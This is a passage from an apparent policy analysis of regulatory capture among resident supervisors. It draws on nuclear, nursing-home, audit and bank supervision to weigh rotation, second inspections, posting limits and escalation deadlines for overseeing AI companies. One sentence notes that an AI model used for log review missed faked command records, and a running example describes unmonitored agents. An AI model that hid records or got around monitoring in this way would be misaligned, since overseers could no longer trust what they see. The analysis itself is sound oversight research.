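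NRC managers now talk to their resident inspectors several times a week, visit one of their plants each quarter, and watch each inspector at work at least once a year if practicable. They record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They use nine questions as a guide, including whether the inspector verifies the company's information, whether the facts support the findings, and how plant staff respond to the inspector's questions. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005) defined objectivity in nearly the same way but was stricter. It required managers to visit a plant every month and assess each inspector in writing against up to seven listed attributes.

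Inspectors may work more carefully when someone is watching. This can be checked in American nursing homes, where federal officials accompany some state inspection teams and rate their work, and reinspect other homes soon after the state team has left. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) covers both kinds of check between 2002 and 2007. In South Dakota, no team received a poor rating for investigating problems or for deciding which ones to cite, but when federal inspectors repeated 12 of the state's inspections, they found that four had missed a serious problem. Twelve is a small sample, and observation does detect some poor work, since six of the nine states that most often missed serious problems also had worse ratings than average for both skills.

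NRC managers also ask the company about the inspector, including whether there have been significant conflicts over findings. This is a good way to find hostile inspectors, but a company has no reason to complain about one who is too lenient. The NRC's interest in managing its inspectors came partly from the industry. *Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs* describes a survey of companies' views, after which the agency named the training, preparation and management of inspectors as an area for improvement.

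Another rule in the current chapter makes gradual capture harder to detect. It requires managers to ensure that inspectors do not chart minor issues or analyse them for trends. This presumably stops inspectors from building a case out of minor issues, but it also leaves the agency without a record that might show a resident slowly losing interest in them.

### Asking supervisors how they feel

An agency could adapt the scale that Veltrop and de Haan used to measure how strongly Dutch supervisors identified with the financial sector, and ask residents about the company they supervise. Answers to such questions correlate with relevant behaviour, at least among auditors. In Svanberg and Öhman's survey, auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to the client and to commit other acts that reduce audit quality.

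But the Dutch supervisors answered anonymously, whereas a resident who thinks a high score could end her posting has a reason to lower it. Even an honest answer may not reveal much. Joan might sincerely deny feeling insulted when someone criticises the company, and still believe whatever Tomas tells her. The scale would also miss any influence that does not work through identification, such as part of the effect that inspiring client leaders had in the survey by Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer. A very low score is not necessarily reassuring, since the supervisor might hate the company.

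The questionnaire would probably work better as an anonymous annual survey of all residents. If the average rose, the agency would learn that its residents were growing more attached to their companies, but not which residents to worry about.

### Comparing a supervisor with her successor

Researchers who study rotation often look at what changes when one inspector replaces another, and an agency could do the same. If a new resident reports twice as many problems in her first six months as her predecessor did in his last six, he may have been letting problems go unreported.

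The number of findings depends on how many problems exist and how many of them the inspector notices. Ten findings could mean that an inspector caught all of ten problems or a fifth of fifty. The count cannot distinguish these cases when nobody knows the inspector's detection rate (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017). A nuclear plant may change little between one resident and the next, but an AI company could release a new model or replace its monitoring system in the month of the handover, changing how many problems there are to find.

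Inspectors also differ in ability. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) compared five people who looked for cracks in images. The crack depth needed for detection differed by about 6 microns between two of them, which is enough to matter in practice, according to the study. Closeness to a company is unlikely to explain that difference. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) also allowed for different detection rates among NRC inspectors in its analysis of more than 1,000 inspections.

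Differences in experience complicate the comparison further. Residents generally told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some said that isolated faults they had noticed early on later formed patterns that led them to deeper problems. A captured veteran might therefore still find more than an objective newcomer. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) reported that NRC residents below senior rank had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant, so many were still newcomers. Callan also thought that a new inspector's fresh "set of eyes" would increase the number of findings, but the agency sees only the combined result of experience, freshness and objectivity.

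If nothing changes when a new resident replaces the old one, both may be objective, or both may have learned the same lenient habits from their colleagues, as newcomers at the New York Fed may have done.

### Sending a second team

Having a second team examine the same matter at nearly the same time removes some of these difficulties. In the nursing-home programme, a federal team of about the same size arrives 10 to 30 working days after the state inspection, and its sample includes at least half of the same residents. For each new problem, the federal team decides whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. Of 976 repeat inspections, about 15% found that the state team had missed at least one serious problem, and about 70% at least one less serious problem. The homes were not a representative sample, so these figures do not give the error rate for all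 state inspections.

A second inspection can also help estimate how many problems neither team found. The method comes from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If most of the second catch is marked, the first was probably a large share of the population. Software engineers apply the same idea to defects in code.

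Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a resident at an AI company records 12 issues over a certain period. A visiting team examines the same period without seeing her list and records 9, of which 6 are also on hers. She has found two thirds of the visitors' issues. If theirs are a fair sample of everything there was to find, she has probably found about two thirds of the total:

Estimated total = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18 issues

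Between them, the two lists contain 15 different issues, so the estimate implies that both teams missed another three.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had five issues in common, it would be about 22, and with seven it would be about 15. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated code inspections and recommended a version of the formula that corrects for bias in small samples. The correction makes little difference here. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 10 / 7 − 1, or about 17.6.

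A larger error arises if the two teams do not work independently. Suppose the company has 36 issues, but its incident reports mention only 18 of them, and both teams work entirely from those reports. They could produce lists of 12 and 9 with 6 in common, and the formula would still give 18. That estimate would cover only the issues in the reports, so the resident would seem to have found two thirds of the company's issues when she had found only one third. The same thing could happen if both teams searched the logs with the same AI model and it missed the same issues for both, as GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the faked command records at OpenAI.

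The basic formula also assumes that every issue is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to notice the obvious ones, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. But if the visitors deliberately look where the resident has not, the lists will overlap little, and she will seem to have missed more than she did. The formula also treats every recorded issue as real, so someone has to check for false alarms before counting. Otherwise, a hostile resident could pad her list with imaginary problems.

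### Which issues did the resident miss?

Even a perfect estimate would show only how much the resident missed, not why. Catching two thirds of the problems may not be a bad result. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review which found that software inspections catch, on average, only 57% of defects in code and design documents. The resident might also be new, overworked or poorly trained. The inspectors at Davis-Besse, for example, were poorly trained in the corrosion of steel. In a 2009 follow-up on nursing homes, GAO examined staff shortages, training and the inspection process as possible reasons for missed problems.

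The agency learns more by checking whether the missed issues were the ones that would have cost the company most. Suppose the visiting team found nine issues, of which four would have delayed a release and five were cheap to fix, and the resident missed three. If all three were among the four expensive ones, the agency should be suspicious. Someone who missed three issues at random would produce this result about once in 21 times. That is unlikely for any one resident, but an agency that tested 20 residents should expect to see it about once by chance.

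Expensive issues may also be harder to find, so the agency should compare issues of similar difficulty. An inexperienced resident will tend to miss difficult issues regardless of their cost to the company. If she misses an easy, expensive issue but catches harder, cheaper ones, inexperience is a poor explanation and capture is more likely. The agency can't tell from this pattern which kind of capture is involved, because a resident who hoped for a job at the company would also have a reason to overlook expensive problems. Some captured residents also wouldn't show the pattern. Joan dropped her finding largely to spare Tomas, and the gap might have cost the company very little to fix.

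A resident may also report an issue but make it sound less serious. GAO distinguishes between problems that state inspectors missed and those they rated too low. The overlap estimate would not catch the second kind of error. If Joan had filed her Friday draft, which described the unmonitored agents as a coverage gap within target, the visiting team would have counted the problem as one she had found. The agency would have to compare how the resident and the visiting team worded and rated each issue, as well as which issues they listed.

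Seeing what the resident considered and rejected would help. An inexperienced supervisor may never notice a gap in the logs, whereas Joan noticed it and talked herself out of reporting it. Her notebook entry, "discussed with company, no concern", is better evidence that she did so than any count of her findings, but her manager would have to read the notebook and ask what she had checked.

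## Does rotating supervisors work, and how long should a posting last?

Rotation probably helps a little. In several industries, inspectors who are new to a site report more problems than those who have been there before, and people who expect a successor seem to report more honestly. But some studies of auditors found no benefit, and the evidence comes from people who visit a site or manage an account, not from supervisors who work inside one company every day. Rotation also has drawbacks. A nuclear inspector generally needs one to two years to learn a new plant, and some would rather resign than move house. The NRC has changed its limit on postings several times since 1978, mostly because of staffing and cost, and set it at ten years in 2026.

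### Why a newcomer might report more

Suppose Joan's agency moves her to another company after three years and sends Marcus to replace her. Marcus may notice more than she did. Joan has heard the phrase "coverage gap" so often that it no longer sounds odd to her, whereas he would ask what it means. Familiarity alone could explain why she stopped noticing, even if she felt no loyalty to the company.

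Marcus also doesn't know Tomas. He has no weekly lunch with Tomas to protect and no memory of him being right last time, so he has less reason to accept an explanation before seeing the network records. If friendship had captured Joan, moving her would remove the cause, at least until Marcus made friends there too.

Rotation could also change Joan's behaviour before she leaves. If she knows that Marcus will take over her files in June, she may be less willing in May to close a question on Tomas's word. Reporting a problem late is embarrassing, but having her successor find it is worse for her career.

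An agency should care which of these effects is largest, because each calls for a different response. A colleague visiting for a week can take a fresh look while Joan stays in her post. The effect on career incentives depends on Joan knowing when she will leave and on her successor checking her old decisions, so the friendship is the only one of the three that gives the agency a reason to move her permanently.

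### Inspectors who return to the same site

*A Tale of Repetition* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee, 2018) studied Florida's restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. The gap was wider if the previous inspector had been there many times.

Jin and Lee attribute the gap partly to fresh eyes and partly to differences in how strict inspectors are and what they look for. Those differences could matter even if no inspector became lenient. If one inspector cares most about refrigerator temperatures, the manager will learn to keep the refrigerator cold. The next inspector may care more about mice, and will find droppings that nobody had asked about. A company could learn a resident's interests in the same way.

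Lost familiarity probably explains less of the result, because a restaurant inspector has little time to befriend anyone. A resident sees the same people every day, so moving her might have a larger effect. But the study compares newcomers with inspectors on their second visit, and provides little evidence about what happens between the fifth and tenth years of a posting.

Factory audits show a similar pattern. Clothing brands and other large buyers pay auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories are safe and treat workers legally. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, and also when the team had less experience or training.

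More experienced auditors therefore tended to find more, while auditors with more experience of the particular factory tended to find less. This favours moving experienced supervisors between sites over replacing them with beginners. A rotation policy could defeat its own purpose if it drove experienced people out of the job.

The study can't easily distinguish the effect of having seen a factory before from the effect of knowing its managers, since both apply to a returning auditor. Auditors also weren't assigned to factories at random. If an auditing firm tends to send people back to factories where the last visit went smoothly, returning auditors will find fewer violations even if their earlier visits haven't made them less observant or more lenient.

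More recorded violations do not always mean more safety, because a newcomer may write up trivial faults that a veteran would rightly ignore. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, 2017) uses a better measure, comparing seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections at medical-device plants with the plants' later product recalls. By that measure, inspections worked less well when the same investigator kept returning to a plant.

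This is the inspector study most relevant to resident supervisors, because recalls are real failures and device factories are complicated. Complacency or a growing reluctance to upset familiar managers would explain the result. But the FDA may also send investigators back to troubled plants because they already know the problems there. In that case, recalls would follow repeat visits even if those inspections were no worse than others.

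### Before the successor arrives

Two studies looked at what people do when they know they are about to hand over their work. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, 2010) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely moved its loan officers to new borrowers, usually after about three years. Officers reported on how likely each borrower was to repay. As the three-year point approached, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, and the bank's lending decisions became more sensitive to them.

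Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to career incentives. Bad news hurt an officer's career prospects less if the officer reported it than if a successor uncovered it. A new officer's perspective or the end of a friendship can't explain it, because the same officer was still dealing with the same borrower.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found something similar in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). They studied China, where the partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, must give up a client after a fixed number of years. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors demand before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the old partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

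The increase in the last year again looks like the effect of a career incentive. The increase in the first year is harder to interpret, because new partners may have noticed more or may have had no obligation to the client's managers. They also had a selfish reason to correct old errors at once, while they could still blame them on someone else.

These results suggest that an agency can get some of the benefit of rotation from supervisors before they move. But a successor can expose only what is in the records. Joan deleted her draft, so Marcus would find only a line in her notebook, if he read it. The incentive would be stronger if supervisors had to keep a note of each finding they dropped and why, and if the agency told every successor to review those notes.

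The handover also needs care. At reactors, the NRC may send a replacement up to 12 months before the current resident leaves, and at fuel plants the two typically overlap for about three months. The newcomer gets an excellent teacher, but may also pick up the departing resident's views about what isn't worth worrying about. Newcomers at the New York Fed may have learned their deference from colleagues in much the same way.

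### Auditors for whom rotation made little difference

American audit partners must hand over a public company's audit after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), by Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, uses data from the American audit regulator to follow partners through this cycle at many companies. On average, it finds no evidence that audits got worse as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved them.

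The changes did have economic effects. Fees rose and audit hours fell over a partner's time with a client. Gipper and colleagues think the accounting firms work hard to prevent disruption around a rotation, which may be one reason quality changes so little.

An earlier study from Taiwan was also discouraging. In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation, Audit Quality, and Market Perception* (2009), Wuchun Chi, Huichi Huang and colleagues examined companies that had to change audit partners under a new rule, and found little evidence that rotation had improved audits. They estimated audit quality from the companies' accounts, by looking for profits that seemed to depend too much on accounting judgements.

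The reason the Chinese results differ is unclear. Adjustments made before publication measure an auditor's firmness more directly than the finished accounts do, so Lennox and colleagues may have detected an effect that other researchers could not. But more adjustments do not guarantee better accounts, and the American study covers large, closely watched companies, which most resemble a bank or an AI developer.

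Rotation may also help less with audit partners than with resident inspectors, because the accounting firm still wants to keep the client after a partner leaves, and most of the team may stay. A new resident inspector works for an agency that the company cannot dismiss. But if an AI company admits evaluators only by invitation, rotating them would be much more like rotating audit partners, because a new evaluator would be under the same pressure to get invited back.

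### Rotation in bank supervision

Many American banks alternate between a federal and a state supervisor at fixed intervals. In a well-known study, *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that the same bank received from each. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. This result shows a difference between federal and state supervisors, so it isn't evidence for rotation.

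The schedule makes this a strong comparison because differences between banks cannot explain the result. But the banks were switching between agencies, not between examiners from the same agency. The federal supervisors were tougher as a group, whether or not an individual examiner had visited before. Agarwal and colleagues link the difference partly to the weight each agency gave the local economy and partly to resources. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. The study is a good argument for having a second agency examine a firm, but it provides no evidence on how long one supervisor should stay.

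Federal banking agencies differ on whether to rotate individual supervisors. In 2024 GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, did not rotate the case managers responsible for its large banks, while the Federal Reserve and the OCC rotated their equivalent staff. GAO raised the matter with the FDIC again in June 2026.

This might seem inconsistent with GAO's 1983 advice to the NRC against compulsory rotation. The difference is largely that a resident inspector lives near the plant, so a new posting can mean selling a house, moving the children to another school and asking a spouse to find work. Someone who supervises from an office can often take on a different firm without moving. Callan made the same point in 1997 about the NRC's project managers, who worked from an office but also dealt with plants frequently. They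 could change plants without relocating, and their normal limit was five years.

### How the NRC chose its limits

The NRC's resident inspector programme should be the best source of evidence on tour length, since the agency has tried almost every plausible limit. It changed its stated reasons nearly as often as it changed the limits.

| From | Longest normal posting | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
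| Late 1970s | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | No trouble with objectivity so far; difficulty keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Risk of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and a supply of experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Saving money on moves |
| 2026 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts and keeping people in them |

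The first limit soon caused problems. The programme began when inflation was high and mortgage rates were rising, and federal moving allowances did not cover the full cost of a move. Callan partly blames this for the high turnover among the first residents. When the NRC extended the limit to five years in 1981, it also put residents on a better pay scale.

The NRC also asked Congress for permission to cover more of its residents' moving costs. It estimated that an average resident would lose about $7,700 on a move. According to GAO, paying more would have raised the agency's annual relocation bill from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million. The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators from the two houses dropped it. Other parts of the government had objected to giving one small group of employees special treatment.

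By then the NRC was afraid to enforce its own rule. In November 1980 its head of inspection had reported that it lost 17% of its reactor inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. A few of those who left were residents, but most worked from regional offices and had either been told they would move to a plant or thought they were likely to be next. All four former regional inspectors GAO contacted said they had left rather than relocate. Training a replacement took 18 to 24 months.

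These numbers measure resistance to becoming a resident. Someone who already lives beside one nuclear plant may object less to living beside another. GAO acknowledged that the NRC had never carried out compulsory rotation and so had no experience of its effect on residents. Of the 32 inspectors posted in the programme's first year, 14 had already moved to other NRC jobs voluntarily, 3 had retired and 6 had resigned.

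GAO's other objection was that most residents needed one to two years to learn a plant. American reactors of that period were not built to a standard design, and each company had its own operating procedures. Compulsory moves would therefore leave inspectors working below their full ability for much of each posting. GAO accepted that seeing several plants would make them better inspectors in the long run.

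GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, and keep the power to transfer an individual when it saw a need. Some regional offices were already giving residents a new boss every three years instead, an alternative GAO liked. This costs almost nothing, and the new manager has no previous assessments of the resident to defend. But he would know the resident's work mainly through reports and visits, so he might not notice what she had stopped reporting.

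In January 1984 the NRC's commissioners accepted GAO's advice and dropped the five-year limit, which the first residents had only begun to reach in 1983.

It came back four years later. Callan writes that managers had gained more experience with the policy by then, but does not describe any loss of objectivity that changed their minds. Managers wanted a "fresh and vigorous look" at each plant, and they wanted experienced residents to return to regional offices and headquarters. The second purpose has nothing to do with capture, since an agency may rotate its residents simply because it needs people in its offices who know how a plant works.

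In 1997, mainly to save money, the commissioners approved a budget that suspended the five-year rule for two years, which was expected to save $1.75 million. According to a footnote, the suspension could also serve as a pilot to test whether a longer limit would be appropriate. The agency decided to phase in a seven-year limit case by case from fiscal year 1998, which began in October 1997, and put the policy into effect generally with a memorandum in September 1998. The limit stayed at seven years until 2025.

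### A limit that few residents reached

Callan's figures suggest that the limit made less difference than all this attention implies. In November 1997 even senior residents had been at their plants for an average of only 2.1 years, against 1.4 for the others. Both figures had fallen since 1994. (They measure time so far, and completed postings would be longer.)

Residents were leaving for other reasons. In fiscal year 1994 the programme lost 11% of its inspectors. In 1997 it lost 22.3%, or 39 people, of whom 17 left the NRC altogether, only one of them to retire. The agency filled some posts with new recruits who had not finished training and had to qualify on the job. If losses continued at 22.3% a year, about 28% of inspectors would still be in the programme after five years, and 17% after seven.

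At many plants, then, the danger was an inspector who had not been there long enough to understand what she saw. The turnover could also lead to capture, because an inexperienced resident depends more on the company's engineers to explain things, which is one way capture begins.

Callan nevertheless wrote that the five-year policy appeared to have helped maintain objectivity. He did not compare residents' early findings with their later ones, or the years with a limit to the years without one. He may be right, but so few people stayed long that the claim would have been hard to check.

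### The move to ten years

By 2024 the NRC's instructions conflicted. Its chapter on objectivity still limited residents to seven years, but a revised chapter on the inspection programme allowed managers to give an inspector another posting at the same plant, even immediately after the last one.

In one such case, which drew a complaint, an inspector served as a resident at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the company that ran it, and then became a resident at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) did not find that the posting had broken the agency's policy, but it found the guidance inconsistent and warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

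The case shows a weakness in any limit that counts only years at a site. If the inspector was attached to the company, or to managers who had moved between the two plants, transferring to the neighbouring reactor would not have weakened that attachment.

In September 2025 the commissioners approved an increase from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) gives one reason for the decision, "the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". Commissioner Hanson had written that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill, and his comments do not mention objectivity (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025).

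The staff who recommended the change concluded that the agency had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity from longer postings, according to a later report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). Those safeguards presumably include managers' visits and annual reviews, which could easily miss a slow drift toward the company's view. In a memorandum on the inspection programme's performance in 2025, Aird (2026) reported a red rating for "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", one of only three among 17 measures. Judging by its name, this measure tracks residents' experience of other sites. A poor score would not show that anyone was biased, but it is awkward for an agency that had just decided to rely more on its other protections.

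The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) has applied the ten-year limit to residents at fuel plants since 29 June 2026, and its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) introduced the limit for reactors on 1 July. A promotion at the same site does not restart the ten years, and a senior official must approve most extensions. Residents should normally stay for at least four years, up from three in 1997.

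The rule on returning to a plant has become stricter. A reactor resident must now spend at least four years in other assignments before she can go back, and the regional administrator must record the reasons for sending her. One factor to consider is whether the plant's senior managers have changed since she left. This is sensible, because her friendships with managers who are still there could survive a four-year absence.

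The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the changes had affected recruitment and retention, but not of how they had affected objectivity. The change would let the NRC study objectivity by comparing what residents find in their eighth, ninth and tenth years with what they found in their fifth, and with what their successors find.

### What a longer posting buys

The main argument for long postings is that less of each one goes on learning. Suppose a resident needs 1.5 years, the middle of the range that residents gave GAO. An OCC examiner gave the same figure for getting to know JPMorgan. If a posting lasts T years, then:

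Share of the posting at full proficiency = (T − 1.5) / T

This gives 50% for a three-year posting and 85% for a ten-year one, but only if everybody stays to the end. If a constant proportion leaves each year and the agency replaces them at once, the share is lower. Writing s for the proportion who stay from one year to the next, it becomes:

Share at full proficiency = (s^1.5 − s^T) / (1 − s^T)

The table uses the NRC's loss rates for 1994 and 1997. These slightly understate how often residents left a plant, because they exclude residents who moved to another plant but stayed in the programme.

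| Longest posting | Everyone stays | 11% leave each year | 22.3% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| 5 years | 70% | 64% | 56% |
| 7 years | 79% | 71% | 62% |
| 10 years | 85% | 77% | 66% |

The gains from longer postings shrink quickly. If everyone stays, raising the limit from three years to five adds 20 percentage points, but raising it from seven to ten adds only about 6. At the 1997 loss rate, raising it from seven to ten adds about 4, while keeping it at seven and halving the losses would add 9.

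An agency has to weigh this against whatever a resident loses by staying. Extending her posting from seven years to ten is worthwhile as long as she performs better in the extra years than she did on average over the first seven, including the time she spent learning. If she is useless for the first 1.5 years and fully effective afterwards, her average over seven years is 79% of her best. The extension is then worthwhile unless her performance in years eight to ten falls more than about 21% below her best. More realistically, a learner might be half as useful as an experienced resident. The seven-year average is then 89%, and a fall of 11% would cancel the gain.

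| Extension | Fall that cancels the gain, if learners are useless | If learners are half as useful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 years | 50% | 25% |
| 5 to 7 years | 30% | 15% |
| 7 to 10 years | 21% | 11% |

Jin and Lee's results suggest roughly how much a resident's performance might fall. If newcomers report 12.7 to 17.5% more violations than returning inspectors, returning inspectors report about 11 to 15% fewer. A fall of that size would be far too small to justify three-year postings at a nuclear plant. It would make seven years about as good as five, and could easily make ten worse than seven. But restaurants are a poor guide to reactors, and nobody knows whether a resident's performance falls by 5% over ten years, by 40%, or not at all. Canada's regulator, which set no limit on the length of postings, reported no problem.

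The calculation also counts all findings equally. A captured resident might keep reporting loose handrails and out-of-date manuals while accepting the company's explanation for the one fault that could cause an accident, and her total would hardly change. An agency that feared this would choose a shorter posting than the table suggests.

Career incentives favour shorter postings too. If people are more careful in the year before a handover and the year after it, as Lennox and colleagues found, those two years make up 40% of a five-year posting but only 20% of a ten-year one. A resident in the second year of a ten-year posting is also unlikely to worry about a successor who won't arrive for at least eight years.

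A limit of five to seven years therefore seems reasonable where a site takes more than a year to learn and changes little afterwards. An AI company changes quickly, so some of what a resident learns there goes out of date, which weakens the case for a long posting. Ten years is defensible if the alternative is a vacant post or a succession of inexperienced residents, which is roughly the NRC's argument for it.

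Any limit on the length of postings does less harm if the postings are staggered. If a plant's two residents each serve seven years and start three and a half years apart, one of them always knows the plant well. In 2011 the New York Fed instead replaced nearly all of its JPMorgan team at once. This broke up any friendships with the bank, but it also left nobody who had worked on the investment office's risks.

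## Do escalation channels and protection for dissent work?

Escalation channels probably help when they force someone to decide by a fixed date, although most of the evidence comes from channels that failed. Protection for dissent probably helps less than its supporters hope, because fear of punishment is only one reason supervisors keep quiet. Both remedies also depend on the supervisor still seeing a problem. They might stop managers from burying an inspector's finding, but they would do little for Joan, who talked herself out of her own finding.

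### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Supervisors had known for years about weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank, which failed two days later. An early estimate put the cost to the federal deposit insurance fund at $22.5 billion, and a later one put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB. It could raise a "matter requiring attention", which a bank may fix in the normal course of business, or a more serious "matter requiring immediate attention". The table shows how many it raised each year, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back.

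| Concerns raised with SVB | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters requiring attention | 10 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Those about liquidity or risk management | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Matters requiring immediate attention | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Those about liquidity or risk management | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in how SVB prepared for a sudden loss of deposits. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Yet the San Francisco Fed rated it satisfactory until 2022, according to a GAO summary on the website beSpacific, and lowered the rating only that June. In July the San Francisco Fed started work on an informal enforcement action, which typically commits a bank to specific corrections, but had not finished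 when SVB failed eight months later.

The FDIC was no faster with Signature. In 2018 it told the bank to improve its liquidity tests and emergency funding plan. In 2019 it lowered the bank's liquidity rating and made 18 more liquidity recommendations. The 2018 recommendations were still open when the bank failed, and the FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before.

These examiners had reported the problems to the banks in writing, usually with the cause and the correction they wanted. The failure came afterwards, when the banks were slow to respond and nobody compelled them to act. The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to weigh before recommending enforcement, such as the number of open concerns and their importance to the bank's safety, but set no threshold for how many concerns were too many. The Federal Reserve also had no enforceable standards for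 bank governance and risk management, although the OCC had introduced some in 2014. Officials replied that they could still act against any unsafe practice.

Vague procedures and weak rules could explain the delay even if the examiners were not captured. But the procedures would not have stopped an examiner who liked the bank's managers from giving them another year.

### Triggers, deadlines and decisions

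To avoid this kind of drift, a channel needs a written trigger, a deadline, a named person who decides, and a recorded reason for the decision.

In August 2023, after Signature's failure, the FDIC began requiring its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a bank has left a serious concern uncorrected for a full examination cycle, usually a year to 18 months. An examiner who decides against enforcement must justify the decision in writing to regional managers, who make the final decision. GAO concluded that such a rule would have made examiners consider action against Signature as early as 2019. They might still have decided against it. FDIC officials said they planned to make escalation compulsory.

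The Federal Reserve defended its looser approach by arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to respond to new kinds of risk. This is a reasonable worry about rules that try to define danger, but it applies much less to a time limit on open problems, since examiners can always act sooner. A time limit also doesn't require agreement on how dangerous a problem is, which would be useful at an AI company, where supervisors have no agreed measure of danger.

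The evidence for deadlines comes from comparing agencies. GAO's second *Bank Supervision* (November 2024) covered all three federal banking regulators. The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action to a bank within 180 days of starting the examination that found the problems. The Federal Reserve had a 50-day target for routine actions but none for complex ones. A 180-day limit running from July 2022 would have required the San Francisco Fed to present its action to SVB by January 2023, two months before the bank failed. That may have been too late to save the bank, but the same limit applied in 2019 or 2021 would have left years.

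GAO found no case in its OCC sample where the OCC failed to escalate when its own criteria seemed to call for it. At one small bank, examiners criticised the management of a fast-growing technology business, began a closer examination about three months later, and took informal and then formal action when the bank did not comply. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the Federal Reserve, unlike the OCC, often has to coordinate with state regulators. A deadline for the supervisor also does not guarantee that the bank will fix the problem, and about 12% of the OCC's concerns stayed open for more than four years.

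There is less evidence for naming a single decision-maker. Most of it comes from interviews for the Federal Reserve OIG's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016). A senior official described confusion about who had the final say over the largest banks, and another interviewee said supervisory team members did not know how to escalate a concern.

The OCC makes its large-bank examiners write down why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter to the bank. In 2016 the San Francisco Fed had a similar form, on which an employee recorded how serious she thought a problem was and the examiner in charge had to respond. Neither GAO nor the inspector general measured whether these records changed any decisions. Written reasons would not have been enough at SVB, where the findings reached the bank and stalled afterwards. They are still worth having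 because a successor or a second team can check them, which nobody could do when the New York Fed dropped its planned examinations of JPMorgan.

GAO's comparison therefore supports triggers and deadlines somewhat more strongly than the other two elements, but no agency appears to have tested any of them by using it on some teams and not others. The Federal Reserve agreed in 2024 to write clearer criteria for escalation. In August 2026 its staff told GAO they were still evaluating the procedures.

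### Vetting meetings

An agency can also drop a finding before the company receives it. The OCC and the Federal Reserve try to prevent this with vetting meetings, at which managers, examiners and specialists discuss a finding before anyone changes or closes it. At the OCC, legal staff may attend too.

The FDIC did not require such meetings for its large banks. A manager who wanted to make a significant change to a report had to discuss it with the examiner in charge, but not with the rest of the team or the agency's specialists. GAO interviewed FDIC staff who worked on four banks. Examiners at two of them said managers had made substantial changes or deletions without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings had been removed from the report until seeing the final version as it went to the bank.

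One team said that management had added a violation to a report without explanation or evidence. A vetting meeting could catch such additions as well as softened findings, so it offers some protection against both hostility and leniency toward a firm.

The FDIC objected that GAO had relied on individual examiners' accounts without hearing the other side. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, so it could ask managers general questions but not give them the details. The complaints are credible but hard to check, and a few interviews cannot show how often managers behaved like this.

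It is also unclear how well vetting meetings protect findings. OCC examiners told GAO that they knew of no case in which their office had told them to change a recommendation, and that disagreements came up early and ended before anyone drafted a recommendation. Good discussions may have persuaded everyone, but Beim described something similar at the New York Fed before the financial crisis, where managers softened findings until everyone could agree on them. A meeting makes it harder for one manager to delete a finding in private, but it also lets a group of colleagues wear the examiner down. Minutes that record who disagreed and why would reduce that danger, and GAO recommended that the FDIC keep them.

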